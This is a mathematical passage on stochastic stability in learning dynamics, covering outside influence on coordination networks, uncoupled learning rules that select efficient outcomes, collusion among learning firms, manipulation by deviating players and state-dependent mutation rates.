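Changing fewer than 5 agents has no effect on which state is stable. When between 6 and 32 agents are changed, the polarised state is the only stable one, and the average payoff falls below its starting level. When 34 or more are changed, all-A is the only stable state. At 34, the stochastic potential is 36 for all-A and 37 for the polarised state, a difference of one mistake.

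Making the chosen agents even more risk-seeking doesn't reduce the required number, because the agents whose attitudes stay the same hold the population back. Adding new risk-seeking agents is therefore less effective than changing existing ones. It takes 51 new agents to make all-A the only stable state, since all 100 original agents still need 67 per cent of the population to play A before they will play it too.

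## A worked case: coordination on a ring under outside influence

In the earlier ring game, each of n players has two neighbours. Matching a neighbour on x gives a payoff of 1 + a, matching on y gives 1, and a mismatch gives 0, where a is between 0 and 1. Under log-linear learning, all-x is the only stochastically stable state. Brown and colleagues add an outsider who wants everyone to play y, such as an advertiser with a competing product or a political rival. In each period, he poses as an extra neighbour who always plays y to k of the n players, which raises each target's payoff from y by 1.

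Whether the outsider succeeds depends on how he picks his targets. He might keep the same ones forever, redraw them at random every period, or choose them after seeing what everyone is playing. The game has a potential function when the targets are fixed but not when they are redrawn at random, so we need resistance trees to analyze the random case.

### Fixed targets

With fixed targets, an exact potential is

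φ = (1 + a) × (links where both play x) + (links where both play y) + (targets who play y).

When a target switches to y, the last term rises by 1, which equals the extra payoff she gets from the outsider. The potential is n(1 + a) at all-x and n + k at all-y, so all-y has the higher potential when a is below k/n. With ten players, three targets and a = 0.25, the potential is 12.5 at all-x and 13 at all-y.

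All-y must also have a higher potential than every mixed profile, and this depends on where the targets sit. Suppose the outsider spreads them evenly, so that any t players in a row include fewer than kt/n + 1 targets. Take a mixed profile in which t players choose y, in p separate blocks. The blocks contain fewer than kt/n + p targets in total. There are t − p links inside the blocks and n − t − p links between x-players, so the potential is less than

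(t − p) + (1 + a)(n − t − p) + kt/n + p = n − p + a(n − t − p) + kt/n.

If a is below k/n, the right-hand side is less than n + k, the potential of all-y. All-y is therefore stochastically stable.

Bunching the targets together gives a different result. With twenty players, ten targets in a row and a = 0.4, the potential is 28 at all-x, 30 at all-y, and 31.6 when the targets play y and the rest play x, so this split is the stable state. The outsider would convert everyone to y by targeting every second player instead. If a is 0.6, which is above k/n, no placement makes all-y stable, but bunching still keeps the ten targets at y.

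The same comparison of all-x with all-y shows that, on any network with m links, k fixed targets can make all-y stable only if a is below k/m. Denser networks are therefore harder to convert. If ten players are all linked to one another, there are 45 links, so nine targets are enough only if a is below 0.2.

Collins and Brown (2020), in *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, use this count to ask how an operator should arrange links before an attack. In their version, choosing y also lowers a player's payoff by a small amount c, and the outsider can attach several impostors to one player. Converting a connected group of n players with m links takes ma + nc impostors, rounded up. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a single impostor converts an isolated pair, but fifty links joined in one line take 31, because the outsider has to convert the whole line at once. They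 find that a network designed for the most harmful outsider is also nearly the best one against an outsider who only wants to promote y, provided he is weak. If he is moderately strong, a network designed for the wrong type can perform poorly.

### Random targets and the missing potential

If the outsider redraws his k targets at random every period, with k between 1 and n − 1, each player is sometimes a target and sometimes not. The resistance of a player's switch is then the lower of its resistances in those two cases.

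A player whose neighbours both play x gets 2 + 2a from x, and from y she gets 0, or 1 if she is a target. Switching to y therefore has resistance 1 + 2a. A player with one neighbour on each action gets 1 + a from x and 1 from y, or 2 from y if she is a target. Since a is below 1, her best response is y when she is a target and x when she is not, so both switches are free. If both neighbours play y, she gets nothing from x and at least 2 from y. This gives the following resistances:

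| neighbours' actions | switch from x to y | switch from y to x |
|---|---|---|
| **both x** | 1 + 2a | 0 |
| **one x, one y** | 0 | 0 |
| **both y** | 0 | 2 |

If these resistances came from a potential, the resistance of a path minus that of its reverse would depend only on where the path starts and ends. A ring of four players is enough to show that it doesn't. Starting from all-x, let the players switch to y one at a time, and for each switch subtract the resistance of switching back:

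| order of switching | first | second | third | fourth | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **adjacent (1, 2, 3, 4)** | 1 + 2a | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2a − 1 |
| **alternating (1, 3, 2, 4)** | 1 + 2a | 1 + 2a | −2 | −2 | 4a − 2 |

Both paths lead from all-x to all-y, but at a = 0.25 their totals are −0.5 and −1, so no single function can account for both. The totals agree only at a = 1/2, where the resistances coincide with those of a game whose potential is the number of matching links.

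The potential disappears because players respond to the outsider's influence in the current period, not to its average. If every player got an extra k/n for playing y in every period, the game would again have a potential, with a value of n + k at all-y, and the threshold would again be k/n.

### The threshold of one half

The tree comparison is short because there are only two recurrent classes, all-x and all-y. In any mixed profile, some x-player has a y-neighbour and can switch to y with zero resistance, whatever her other neighbour plays. Likewise, some y-player has an x-neighbour and can switch to x with zero resistance. Zero-resistance paths therefore lead from every mixed profile to both all-x and all-y.

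Leaving all-x requires one player to switch to y while both neighbours play x, which has resistance 1 + 2a. Players next to those who have switched can then follow one at a time, with zero resistance, until everyone plays y. Leaving all-y requires one player to switch to x while both neighbours play y, which has resistance 2, and the remaining switches again have zero resistance. Each root has one tree, so the stochastic potential is 1 + 2a for all-y and 2 for all-x. The only stochastically stable state is therefore all-y if a is below 1/2 and all-x if a is above 1/2.

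Brown and colleagues reach the same threshold, although they swap the two exit resistances in their printed proof. They also assign zero resistance to every move that doesn't start at all-x or all-y, but a player in the middle of a long block can switch only by mistake, which has positive resistance. Neither error affects the result, because the minimum-resistance paths never use such moves after the first step.

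Without the outsider, the path from all-x to all-y had resistance 2 + na, because almost every player who switched after the first incurred a loss of a. Random targeting removes all of those losses, because however few targets the outsider has, there is a positive probability that he is next to each of these players when they switch. On the path back to all-x, the players can all switch in periods when he is elsewhere. Random outsiders therefore help y spread but do not protect it once it is established, as Brown and colleagues point out.

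### Why k drops out, and where it still matters

The number of targets k affects only how often a given player is a target, and constant factors like k/n don't change resistances. This argument doesn't depend on the ring structure, and Brown and colleagues prove that on every network, the threshold under random targeting is the same for every k from 1 to n − 1. At k = n the threshold jumps because every player is always a target. On the ring it rises from 1/2 to 1, the same value as with n fixed targets.

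The constants still affect how often the players are at each state. When noise is low, the cheapest way from all-x to all-y is for one block of y-players to grow around the ring. The first switch and the n − 2 steps at the edges of the block each need a target, which contributes a factor of k/n. The last switch needs no help. On the way back, the corresponding n − 1 switches each need a player who is not a target, which contributes (n − k)/n. The long-run odds are therefore close to

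μ(all-y) / μ(all-x) ≈ (k/(n − k))^(n − 1) × exp(β(1 − 2a)).

The theorem concerns only the second factor, which eventually outgrows the first as β increases, but β may have to be extremely high. With ten players, one target and a = 0.4, the first factor is about 3 in a billion. All-y is stochastically stable, yet it becomes more common than all-x only once β exceeds 99. At that precision, the players would take more than 10⁷⁷ periods to leave all-x. With nine targets and a = 0.6, only all-x is stochastically stable, yet all-y stays more common until β reaches 99.

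*Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) studies the practical version of this question for coordination games without an outsider: what is the smallest β at which players on a given network reach the potential maximiser with a required probability?

### A check with three players

The smallest ring has three players. With one target, the threshold is 1/3 if the target is fixed and 1/2 if the outsider redraws it. When a is between these values, all-y should be stable under random targeting but not under fixed targeting.

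Brown and colleagues computed the stationary distributions numerically. At a = 0.25, below both thresholds, the expected share of y-players rises toward 100 per cent as β increases under either kind of targeting. At a = 0.375, between the thresholds, the share rises with β if targeting is random and falls with β if it is fixed.

For fixed targets the odds of all-y against all-x are exp(β(1 − 3a)), and for random targets they are close to exp(β(1 − 2a))/4. At a = 0.375 and β = 20, the players spend about 8 per cent of their time at all-y if the target is fixed, and about 97 per cent if it is random. The factor of 1/4 is close enough to 1 for the limit to be a good guide at moderate β, but with ten players and one target the corresponding factor is only 1/9⁹.

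### Targets chosen by state

An outsider who sees the current profile can defend as well as attack. To attack, he targets an x-player with a y-neighbour, who then switches to y without losing any payoff. To defend, he targets a y-player with an x-neighbour. She now gets 2 from y and 1 + a from x, so switching to x lowers her payoff by 1 − a.

With one target, he can attack but can't defend effectively, because a block of x-players has two ends and can grow at the end he leaves open. The exit costs are the same as under random targeting, and the threshold is again 1/2.

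With two targets, he can defend against a single x-player by targeting both of her neighbours. The second player to switch to x then loses 1 − a, which raises the resistance of leaving all-y from 2 to 3 − a. Once two players have switched, he again needs one target for attack, so he can no longer target the neighbours at both ends. The resistance of leaving all-x is still 1 + 2a, so all-y is stable when a is below 2/3.

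He could instead keep defending both ends of longer x-blocks. This creates m additional recurrent classes in which some players choose x and others y. But when a is close to 2/3, leaving each of these classes has resistance 1 − a, and both the tree rooted at all-x and the tree rooted at all-y must include these m exits. The m terms therefore cancel when we compare the trees, and the threshold stays at 2/3.

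With three targets he can defend both ends of the longest x-block and attack at the same time. To get from all-y to all-x, the first player loses 2, the next n − 2 players lose 1 − a each, and the last switches for free because both of her neighbours already play x. All-y is stable if

1 + 2a < 2 + (n − 2)(1 − a),

which means that a is below (n − 1)/n. More targets don't help unless he can target everyone. If at least one player is not a target at all-y, the players can reach all-x from any profile at a total resistance of at most 2 + (n − 2)(1 − a). When a is above (n − 1)/n, this is less than the resistance of leaving all-x, so all-x passes Ellison's radius–coradius test.

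For ten players, all-y can be made stable when a is below these values:

| targets k | fixed | random | chosen by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **2** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| **3** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **5** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **9** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An outsider who can't see the action profile does better by targeting players at random if he can reach fewer than half of them, and by targeting a fixed set if he can reach more than half.

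Resistance trees work in all three cases because the outsider's choice depends at most on the current profile, so the profiles still form a Markov chain.

### How long the outsider has to wait

Brown and colleagues also simulated ten players with β = 2, starting from all-x, and recorded how long they took to first reach all-y. They varied k from 1 to 9 and a from 0.2 to 0.6, and concluded that stochastic stability predicts this short-run behaviour poorly.

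With one random target, for example, the wait is almost a hundred times as long at a = 0.6 as at a = 0.4. But the resistance of leaving all-x rises only from 1.8 to 2.2, which at β = 2 should make the wait about 2.2 times as long.

Most of the difference comes from the steps that have zero resistance in the limit. A player at the edge of a y-block chooses y with probability 0.36 at a = 0.4 and 0.28 at a = 0.6, averaged over whether she is a target. The odds that the block grows instead of shrinking therefore fall from 0.55 to 0.38. Over the eight edge steps, this drop multiplies the wait by about 18, and the higher exit resistance brings the total factor to about 40. At β = 2, an untargeted player at the edge also chooses y by mistake fairly often, whereas the minimum-resistance path in the limit includes no such mistakes.

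The simulations reproduce some of the ranking in the table. When k is small and a is large, choosing targets by state is at least ten times as fast as either of the other methods, and targeting by state becomes much faster when k rises from 2 to 3. With one target and a of at least 0.4, fixed targeting takes at least twice as long as random targeting. Elsewhere these two are hard to tell apart, and as k approaches n all three methods take nearly the same time.

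### An outsider who wants to do damage

In a follow-up, Paarporn and colleagues studied an outsider who instead wants to minimise the players' total payoff and may pose as a neighbour playing either x or y. They measured the damage by efficiency, the total payoff in the worst stochastically stable state divided by the highest possible total. If everyone plays y, efficiency is 1/(1 + a), but a mixture of x and y can be worse because mismatched neighbours get nothing from each other.

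At a = 0.6, all-y has an efficiency of 62.5 per cent. The worst pattern he can sustain on a large ring repeats seven y-players followed by two x-players, with an efficiency of about 53 per cent. With fixed targets, he needs to influence eight of every nine players to hold this pattern. If he moves his targets in response to play, he needs only about two of every nine, because he can concentrate on the ends of the y-blocks.

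They also compared the value of knowing the network with that of being able to move. On a large ring, an outsider who can move but doesn't know who is linked to whom can bring efficiency down to 1/(1 + a), however small his share of targets. An outsider who knows the ring but must keep his targets fixed can convert a stretch of it by targeting a fraction a of the players there. If he can target a share g of all players, with g no larger than a, efficiency falls to 1 − g/(1 + a). At a = 0.5 and g = 0.2, efficiency is 67 per cent with the outsider who can move and 87 per cent with the one who knows the ring. Moving is more valuable when g is below a, and knowing the network when g is above a.

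The first of these results combines fixed and random targets. Suppose the outsider always targets the same t players and draws his other targets at random. Then y can still spread with zero resistance once it has a foothold, so the resistance of leaving all-x is 1 + 2a. But when x spreads from all-y, each permanent target loses 1 − a by switching, except one who can switch last, after both of her neighbours. The resistance of leaving all-y is therefore 2 + (t − 1)(1 − a), and all-y is stable when a is below t/(t + 1). With ten players and five targets, fixing four targets and drawing the fifth at random raises the threshold to 0.8, whereas purely fixed or purely random targeting gives 0.5. The outsider doesn't need to see the profile or know the players' positions. On a large ring, targeting even a small share of players allows many permanent targets, so the threshold approaches 1.

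Adding links protects the players. If each player is linked to the *d* nearest players on either side, an outsider who doesn't know the network cannot do any damage when *a* is at least 1/*d*, whether or not he can move. The ordinary ring, with *d* = 1, is the most vulnerable network in this family.

Paarporn and colleagues checked their predictions with simulations of a million periods at β = 25. The simulations of the moving outsider without network knowledge started from random profiles. With 30 players, average efficiency was 0.769, 0.678 and 0.588 for a = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, close to the predicted 0.769, 0.667 and 0.588. These runs are a weak test of which equilibrium is stochastically stable. At a = 0.3, leaving all-x takes on the order of exp(25 × 1.6), or 10¹⁷, periods, so a run that reaches either equilibrium will stay there. The simulations of the other three kinds of outsider started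 in the predicted state, so they show only that it persists.

An operator can also defend the players by changing the payoffs they respond to. In *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden, 2019), the operator replaces a in the players' decision rule with a higher number b, while their actual payoffs stay the same. The outsider attaches one impostor, playing x or y, to every player on a connected network of at least three. If b is above 3/2, the outsider can't do any damage on any such network. The hardest case to protect is a line of three players with three y-impostors, where the potential is 2 + 3 = 5 at all-y and 2(1 + b) at all-x.

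But exaggerating the value of x makes the players more vulnerable to an outsider who can force some of them to play y permanently. The forced players' neighbours may then keep playing x when they would be better off playing y. In the worst case, this reduces efficiency to (1 + a)/(1 + b). With a = 0.5 and b = 1.6, the players could lose 42 per cent of the best total payoff still available to them, whereas they would lose nothing if the operator had left b equal to a.

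## Learning rules designed to select a chosen outcome

The previous sections derived resistances from an assumption about how people make mistakes, but an engineer who programs the players can choose the resistances. Shah and Marden give the example of a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it. The engineer wants to maximize the farm's total power but has no accurate model of how the turbines affect one another.

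A learning rule is completely uncoupled if a player bases her choices only on her own past actions and payoffs. She can't compute a best response because she doesn't see the other players' actions or the payoffs her other actions would have given her. Log-linear learning, which selects the potential maximiser in a potential game, is not completely uncoupled because each player compares the payoffs of all her actions. Completely uncoupled rules can still select particular outcomes, even in games without a potential function, if a player's payoff determines how likely she is to settle on an action or abandon it.

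### Selecting the highest total payoff

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, proposed such a rule. Each player is either content or discontent and remembers a baseline action and a baseline payoff. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A content player almost always repeats her baseline action, while a discontent player picks an action at random. If a player is discontent, or if her action or payoff differs from her baseline, she then decides whether to accept what she got as her new baseline:

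| event | probability | resistance |
|---|---|---|
| **a content player experiments with another action** | ε^c | c |
| **a player accepts a payoff of u and is content** | ε^(1 − u) | 1 − u |
| **a player rejects a payoff of u and is discontent** | 1 − ε^(1 − u) | 0 |

The constant c is at least n, the number of players, so a single experiment is no more likely, in order of ε, than all n players accepting payoffs of zero at once.

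In the unperturbed process, content players never experiment and discontent players never accept. If everyone is content and receives her baseline payoff, nothing changes, so each action profile gives one recurrent class. The only other recurrent class consists of states in which everyone is discontent.

The players leave a settled profile when one of them experiments and becomes discontent, which has resistance c. Her random choices then change another player's payoff, making that player discontent too, and the discontent spreads to everyone without further resistance. The n players can then settle on any profile a if they all happen to choose it and accept their payoffs. This has resistance n − W(a), where W(a) is the total payoff.

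With K action profiles, these moves form a tree rooted at a with a resistance of

c(K − 1) + n − W(a).

The minimum resistance of a tree rooted at a is that of K − 1 experiments plus n − W(a). The tree must contain an exit from each of the other K − 1 profiles, and each exit needs an experiment. On the path from discontent to a, each player must at some point accept her payoff at a, and the resistances of these acceptances add up to n − W(a). A tree rooted at the discontent class needs K experiments, which gives it a higher resistance than the minimum for a tree rooted at a profile. The stochastically stable profiles are therefore those with the highest total payoff, whether or not they are Nash equilibria.

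Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 0.5 each at (A, A) and 0.2 each at (B, B). If they choose differently, the one who plays B gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. B is always the better reply, so (B, B) is the only equilibrium. With c = 2, the stochastic potential is 7 at (A, A), 7.2 at each mixed profile and 7.6 at (B, B). Because (A, A) has the lowest potential, the players spend most of their time there when ε is small.

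But ε has to be very small. The gap of 0.2 makes (A, A) more common than either mixed profile by a factor of order ε^(−0.2). This factor reaches 100 only when ε falls to about 10^(−10), and the players then stay at each profile for roughly 10²⁰ periods.

### Interdependence

The proof relies on discontent spreading to every player, so Marden and colleagues' theorem assumes that the game is interdependent. This means that at every action profile, any group that leaves someone out can affect the payoff of at least one player outside the group by changing its own actions.

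In the following game from Shah and Marden's paper, the column player has no influence on the row player:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.9 |
| **B** | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The total payoff is highest at (A, B), at 0.9. But the row player can now remain content while the column player is discontent, which adds two recurrent classes, one for each of the row player's actions. The minimum tree rooted at (B, B) has a resistance of 3c + 1.9, and the one rooted at (A, B) has a resistance of 3c + 2, so (B, B) is the stable profile even though its total payoff is only 0.2. The row player learns to choose what is best for herself because the column player cannot make her discontent.

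### Selecting among equilibria

Young introduced a related rule, trial-and-error learning, in 2009. In 2012 Bary Pradelski and Young gave a version that selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. It adds two moods, hopeful and watchful, so that players do not react immediately when someone else experiments.

A content player experiments with probability ε. If this lowers her payoff or leaves it unchanged, she returns to her old action. If it raises her payoff, she accepts the new action with resistance G, which is smaller for larger gains. If a content player's payoff changes while she keeps her action, she becomes hopeful after a rise or watchful after a fall, and waits one period. If the payoff returns to its old level, she becomes content again. If a rise lasts, she adopts the higher payoff as her baseline, and if a fall lasts, she becomes discontent. A discontent player tries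 actions at random and accepts a payoff of u with resistance F(u), which is smaller for higher payoffs.

The recurrent classes are again the settled profiles and the discontent class, but some settled profiles are now harder to leave than others. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by experimenting alone, so a single experiment has no permanent effect. Two experiments in a row by the same player can make another player's change in payoff last, which leads to general discontent. Leaving an equilibrium therefore has resistance 2. At any other profile, some player can gain by experimenting and accept the result, which has resistance 1 + G, less than 2 because the designer keeps G below 1.

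Such a move by one player either permanently lowers someone else's payoff, which leads to discontent, or leads to a new profile where the mover is better off and nobody is worse off. The second case can't repeat forever because the total payoff rises each time. A tree can therefore use the lowest-resistance exit from every profile except its root. The tree's resistance is the sum of the resistances of these exits, plus the resistance of moving from discontent to the root, which is the sum of F over the players' payoffs at the root.

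If the root is an equilibrium, the tree's resistance depends only on the last term and the number of other equilibria. Every equilibrium has the same exit resistance, so the stochastically stable equilibrium is the one with the lowest sum of F. If F falls linearly with the payoff, this is the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

If a game has an equilibrium and F and G are small enough, no profile that isn't an equilibrium can be stable. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* requires F to be at most F₀/n and G to be less than G₀, where F₀ + G₀ is at most 1. Moving the root from an equilibrium to a non-equilibrium profile adds an exit with resistance 2 and removes one with resistance 1 + G, a net increase of more than 1 − G₀. The resistance of the players' acceptances can fall by at most F₀ in total, which is too little to offset that increase.

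For the prisoner's dilemma, let F(u) = (1 − u)/4 and let G be one quarter of 1 minus the gain. The two rules then give these stochastic potentials:

| state | total payoff | Marden and colleagues' rule, c = 2 | trial-and-error learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(A, A)** | 1 | 7 | 4.65 |
| **each mixed profile** | 0.8 | 7.2 | 4.675 |
| **(B, B)** | 0.4 | 7.6 | 3.975 |
| **everyone discontent** | – | 8 | 5.575 |

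Trial-and-error learning selects the equilibrium (B, B), although it has the lowest total payoff. If a game has no pure equilibrium, the stable profiles balance a high total payoff with a small gain for any player who could improve by deviating.

### Random payoffs

Under the original trial-and-error rule, players experiment even when they already receive the highest possible payoff of 1. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* removes these experiments. If some profile gives every player a payoff of 1, the players now reach such a profile with probability 1 and never leave it. Otherwise, the new rule selects the same outcomes as the original.

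The second part of the paper deals with random payoffs. A player might think a random drop in her payoff means that someone else has changed their action. Random payoffs can also take infinitely many values, which would make the state space infinite. In the modified rule, all players therefore keep their actions fixed for a block of τ rounds and average their payoffs. They sort the averages into bins of width δ and ignore any change to a neighbouring bin.

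The block length is τ₀ log(1/ε), rounded up, so it increases as experiments become rarer. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean, the probability that a player's average is wrong by δ or more is at most

2 exp(−2τδ²) ≤ 2ε^(2τ₀δ²).

A misleading average thus behaves like a transition with a resistance of at least 2τ₀δ². A large enough τ₀ makes it too rare to affect the minimum tree, but it also lengthens each block. With δ = 0.1, a resistance of 2 requires τ₀ = 100, and each block lasts 461 rounds at ε = 0.01.

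With suitable block lengths and bins, the stable states are approximately those of the rule without random payoffs. The rule can't distinguish two profiles whose total payoffs are too close. Narrower bins improve accuracy but need longer blocks.

### Reinforcement and aspirations

The blocks work only if all the players start them at the same time. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, avoids this coordination by having players change their behaviour gradually. Each player chooses her action from a list of probabilities and raises the probability of whatever she has just played. If x is the probability of that action, it becomes

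x + s(1 − x)φ,

where s is a small step size. The factor φ depends on her payoff and her aspiration level, a slowly moving average of her past payoffs. If the payoff u is at least her aspiration ρ, then φ = u. If it is lower, φ falls to u − ζ(ρ − u), where ζ is a positive constant, but never below a small positive minimum.

Suppose a player chooses between two actions with equal probability, gets a payoff of 0.6 from the first, and has a step size of 0.1. If her aspiration is 0.6 or less, the probability of the first action rises to 0.53. If her aspiration is 0.8 and ζ = 2, it rises only to 0.51. Because a single payoff changes the probabilities so little, random errors in the payoffs have little effect.

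Players also tremble, choosing an action uniformly at random with a small probability λ. The state space is infinite because the probabilities and aspirations vary continuously. Chasparis shows that, as λ goes to zero, a finite chain on the states where every player has settled on one action describes the long-run behavior. In each step, one player trembles and everyone then adjusts until play settles again. Resistance trees on this chain identify the stable states.

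The result covers games with positive payoffs that are weakly acyclic in a broader sense than Young's, because paths to equilibrium may use any improving move, not just best responses. If the step size and payoff errors are small enough, all stochastically stable states are pure Nash equilibria. Chasparis also shows that the stable equilibria can be found by minimising a derived quantity, and gives conditions under which they are Pareto efficient, meaning no other profile is better for everyone.

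### Players who test their beliefs

In the hypothesis-testing model of *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, players know their own payoff functions and respond to their beliefs about the others by a logit rule with fixed, high precision. After a long block of play, a player may test her belief. She replaces it if it fails. If it passes, she still replaces it with probability ε^f(u), where u is the payoff she expects and f is a positive, increasing function, so players who expect higher payoffs explore less.

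In the unperturbed process, tests make no errors and players keep any belief that passes. The recurrent classes are the consistent states, in which every player's belief is close to how the others play. With suitable parameters, each of these states is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The theorem therefore also covers games without a pure equilibrium.

To leave a consistent state, at least one player must replace a belief that has passed its test. The least satisfied player does so most easily, with a resistance equal to the lowest value of f(u) among the players. By assumption, she can pick a new belief that conflicts with how the others are playing and leads her to act in a way that conflicts with their beliefs. Every player's test then fails, and the players can adopt the beliefs of any other consistent state with no further resistance.

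The resistance between two consistent states therefore depends only on the one the players leave, as it did under the logit rule in the connected games described earlier. If R(z) is the resistance of leaving z, every tree rooted at z has the same total:

γ(z) = (sum of R over all consistent states) − R(z).

The stochastically stable state is again the one that is hardest to leave. When every player has the same f, the rule selects the equilibrium that gives its worst-off player the highest payoff.

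This reverses the prediction for the two workers. Each worker gets 5 in both-high and 3 in both-low or the mixed equilibrium. If f(u) = u and we treat each equilibrium as one state, the exit resistances are 5, 3 and 3, and the stochastic potentials are 6 for both-high and 8 for each of the others. Both-high is stable because neither worker has much reason to explore. The risk of choosing high effort against a partner who chooses low decided the outcome in the large population, but it has no effect here.

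Players can also use different functions. Suppose two people choose between the opera and a football match. The first gets 2 and the second 1 if both go to the opera, and the reverse if both go to the match. They get nothing if they go to different places. If both use f(u) = u, both equilibria have an exit resistance of 1, the lower of the two payoffs, so they tie. If the second person uses u − 0.1 instead, the exit resistance falls to 0.9 at the opera and stays at 1 at the match. Only the match is then stable, so the second person, who is harder to satisfy, gets the equilibrium she prefers.

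### Collusion between firms

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends this model to Markov games, in which current actions can change the game the players face next. A player now judges a strategy by its expected future payoffs, discounted over time. She may see only noisy signals of the others' actions, provided the signals let her distinguish any two ways the others might play. The exit resistance of a state is again the lowest transformed value among the players, so the tree argument is the same.

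The result applies to repeated Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-period Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, each would earn 18, but either firm could earn 20 by raising its output to 4 or 5 while the other stayed at 3.

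Firms that remember past outputs can deter this. Each firm produces 3, or 4 if either of the last two signals reveals a deviation. A deviating firm gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so patient firms will not deviate. Producing 4 in every period is still an equilibrium, but it gives the worst-off firm less. Since the rule selects the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off firm, every stable state must give each firm nearly 18 or more.

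The general theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The one-period game has a strict pure Nash equilibrium, and some other combination of outputs gives every firm a higher profit.
- Firms remember enough past signals, care enough about the future, and observe outputs with sufficiently rare errors.
- All firms use the same increasing function f, and their other learning parameters are suitable.
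- During a learning block, firms can restart the game many times from an empty history while keeping their strategies fixed.

Under these conditions, the least profitable firm in every stable state earns more than the least profitable firm in the one-period equilibrium. When firms differ, a firm that did well in the one-period equilibrium could still earn less than it did there. If the firms have identical costs and the one-period equilibrium is symmetric, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest that equal outputs allow. This is the monopoly level when equal outputs also maximise joint profit, as they do in the example.

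Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable in this setting, although no firm aims to maximise joint profit. Their theorem concerns a particular learning rule that already favours the worst-off firm. The rule also requires firms to have a model of the market and to coordinate their learning blocks and restarts. If two firms each choose among seven output levels and see one another's outputs exactly, there are 2,401 possible histories of two periods and about 282 million of five. Longer memory never lowers the selected minimum value, as the firms calculate it from their beliefs, but it quickly makes the strategies hard to compute.

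### One player who follows a different rule

These theorems assume that every player follows the prescribed rule or a close variant of it. Shah and Marden study Marden and colleagues' rule when one player does not follow it.

If one player chooses at random in every period, the others' payoffs keep changing and they never settle on an action. In every stable state they are all discontent, and the players visit every action profile equally often. A player who never changes her action can also prevent the best outcome. Suppose the first player in the prisoner's dilemma always chooses A, which is her part of the best outcome. The second player then gets 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B and settles on B, so the total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8.

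A stubborn player can also remove interdependence. When the third player always chooses B, one interdependent three-player game reduces to the earlier game in which the column player could not affect the row player. The first two players could have a total payoff of 0.9 but end up with 0.2.

No completely uncoupled rule can prevent this in every interdependent game. Suppose we change the three-player game so that the second player gets 0 instead of 0.9 at the profile that used to be best. The first player should now choose B instead of A. But with the third player fixed, her own payoffs are the same in both games, 0 from A and 0.1 from B, so she cannot tell which game she is in.

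Players can also deviate for their own benefit. In Shah and Marden's version of the rule, the acceptance resistance is b(1 − u), with b at most 1. If one player uses b′ while everyone else uses b, the stable profiles maximise the others' total payoff plus b′/b times hers. A higher b′ makes her more reluctant to accept low payoffs and gives her own payoff more weight. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the second player uses b = 1/2 and the first uses b′ = 1, the weighted total is 1.5 at (A, A) and 1.6 at (B, A), so (B, A) becomes stable and the first player gets 0.8 instead of 0.5.

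If the others already use b = 1, she can't gain in this way, but she can switch to a rule under which she never experiments while content but sometimes becomes discontent even when nothing has changed. She does so more readily when her payoff is below the highest she could get. The others can't settle while she remains discontent, so every stable profile gives her the highest payoff she can get anywhere in the game.

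Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule that always maximises the total payoff can be manipulated in this way in some game. A player can follow the rule exactly but feed it false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player replaces her payoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9, and leaves 0 unchanged. The apparent total becomes 0.9 at (B, A), 0.8 at (A, B), 0.52 at (A, A) and 0.21 at (B, B). The rule therefore selects (B, A), where her true payoff is 0.8. The second player sees only her own payoffs, so she can't detect the deception. Shah and Marden suggest that the other players may need to communicate or coordinate to protect themselves against such a player.

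## How the selected equilibrium depends on the noise

Every prediction so far depends on an assumption about how quickly mistakes become rare. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the probability of a mistake differ between states and vanish at different speeds. They proved that, for any stationary distribution of the unperturbed process, some choice of mistake rates selects it, so a prediction is credible only to the extent that its assumed mistake rates are justified.

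### Mistake rates that differ between states

Their example is a symmetric game in which the row player's payoffs are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 4 | 6 |

Everyone plays everyone else, and all players simultaneously best-respond to the previous period's actions. B is the best response if more than 40 per cent of the others play it, the same threshold as for low effort in the workers' game. With ten players, it takes four simultaneous mistakes to leave all-A and seven to leave all-B. So if the probability of a mistake is ε in every state, all-B is the only stochastically stable state, even though everyone earns 6 there and 8 at all-A.

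Suppose that players slip with probability ε^a in the states from which best responses lead to all-A, and with probability ε elsewhere. Each mistake on the way out of all-A has resistance a, so leaving all-A has resistance 4a, while leaving all-B still has resistance 7. All-A is the stochastically stable state once a exceeds 7/4. With a hundred players the threshold is 61/40, and it approaches 3/2 as the population grows, because the shares of players who must make mistakes to leave all-A and all-B approach 40 and 60 per cent respectively.

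If a = 7/4, the probabilities of leaving all-A and all-B are of the same order in ε, so constant factors decide the long-run shares. Suppose each of the ten players slips with probability cε^(7/4) near all-A and ε near all-B. Leaving all-A takes four slips and leaving all-B takes seven, and there are 210 ways to choose four players and 120 ways to choose seven. The long-run odds of all-A against all-B therefore approach 4 to 7c⁴, and varying c can produce any split between the two.

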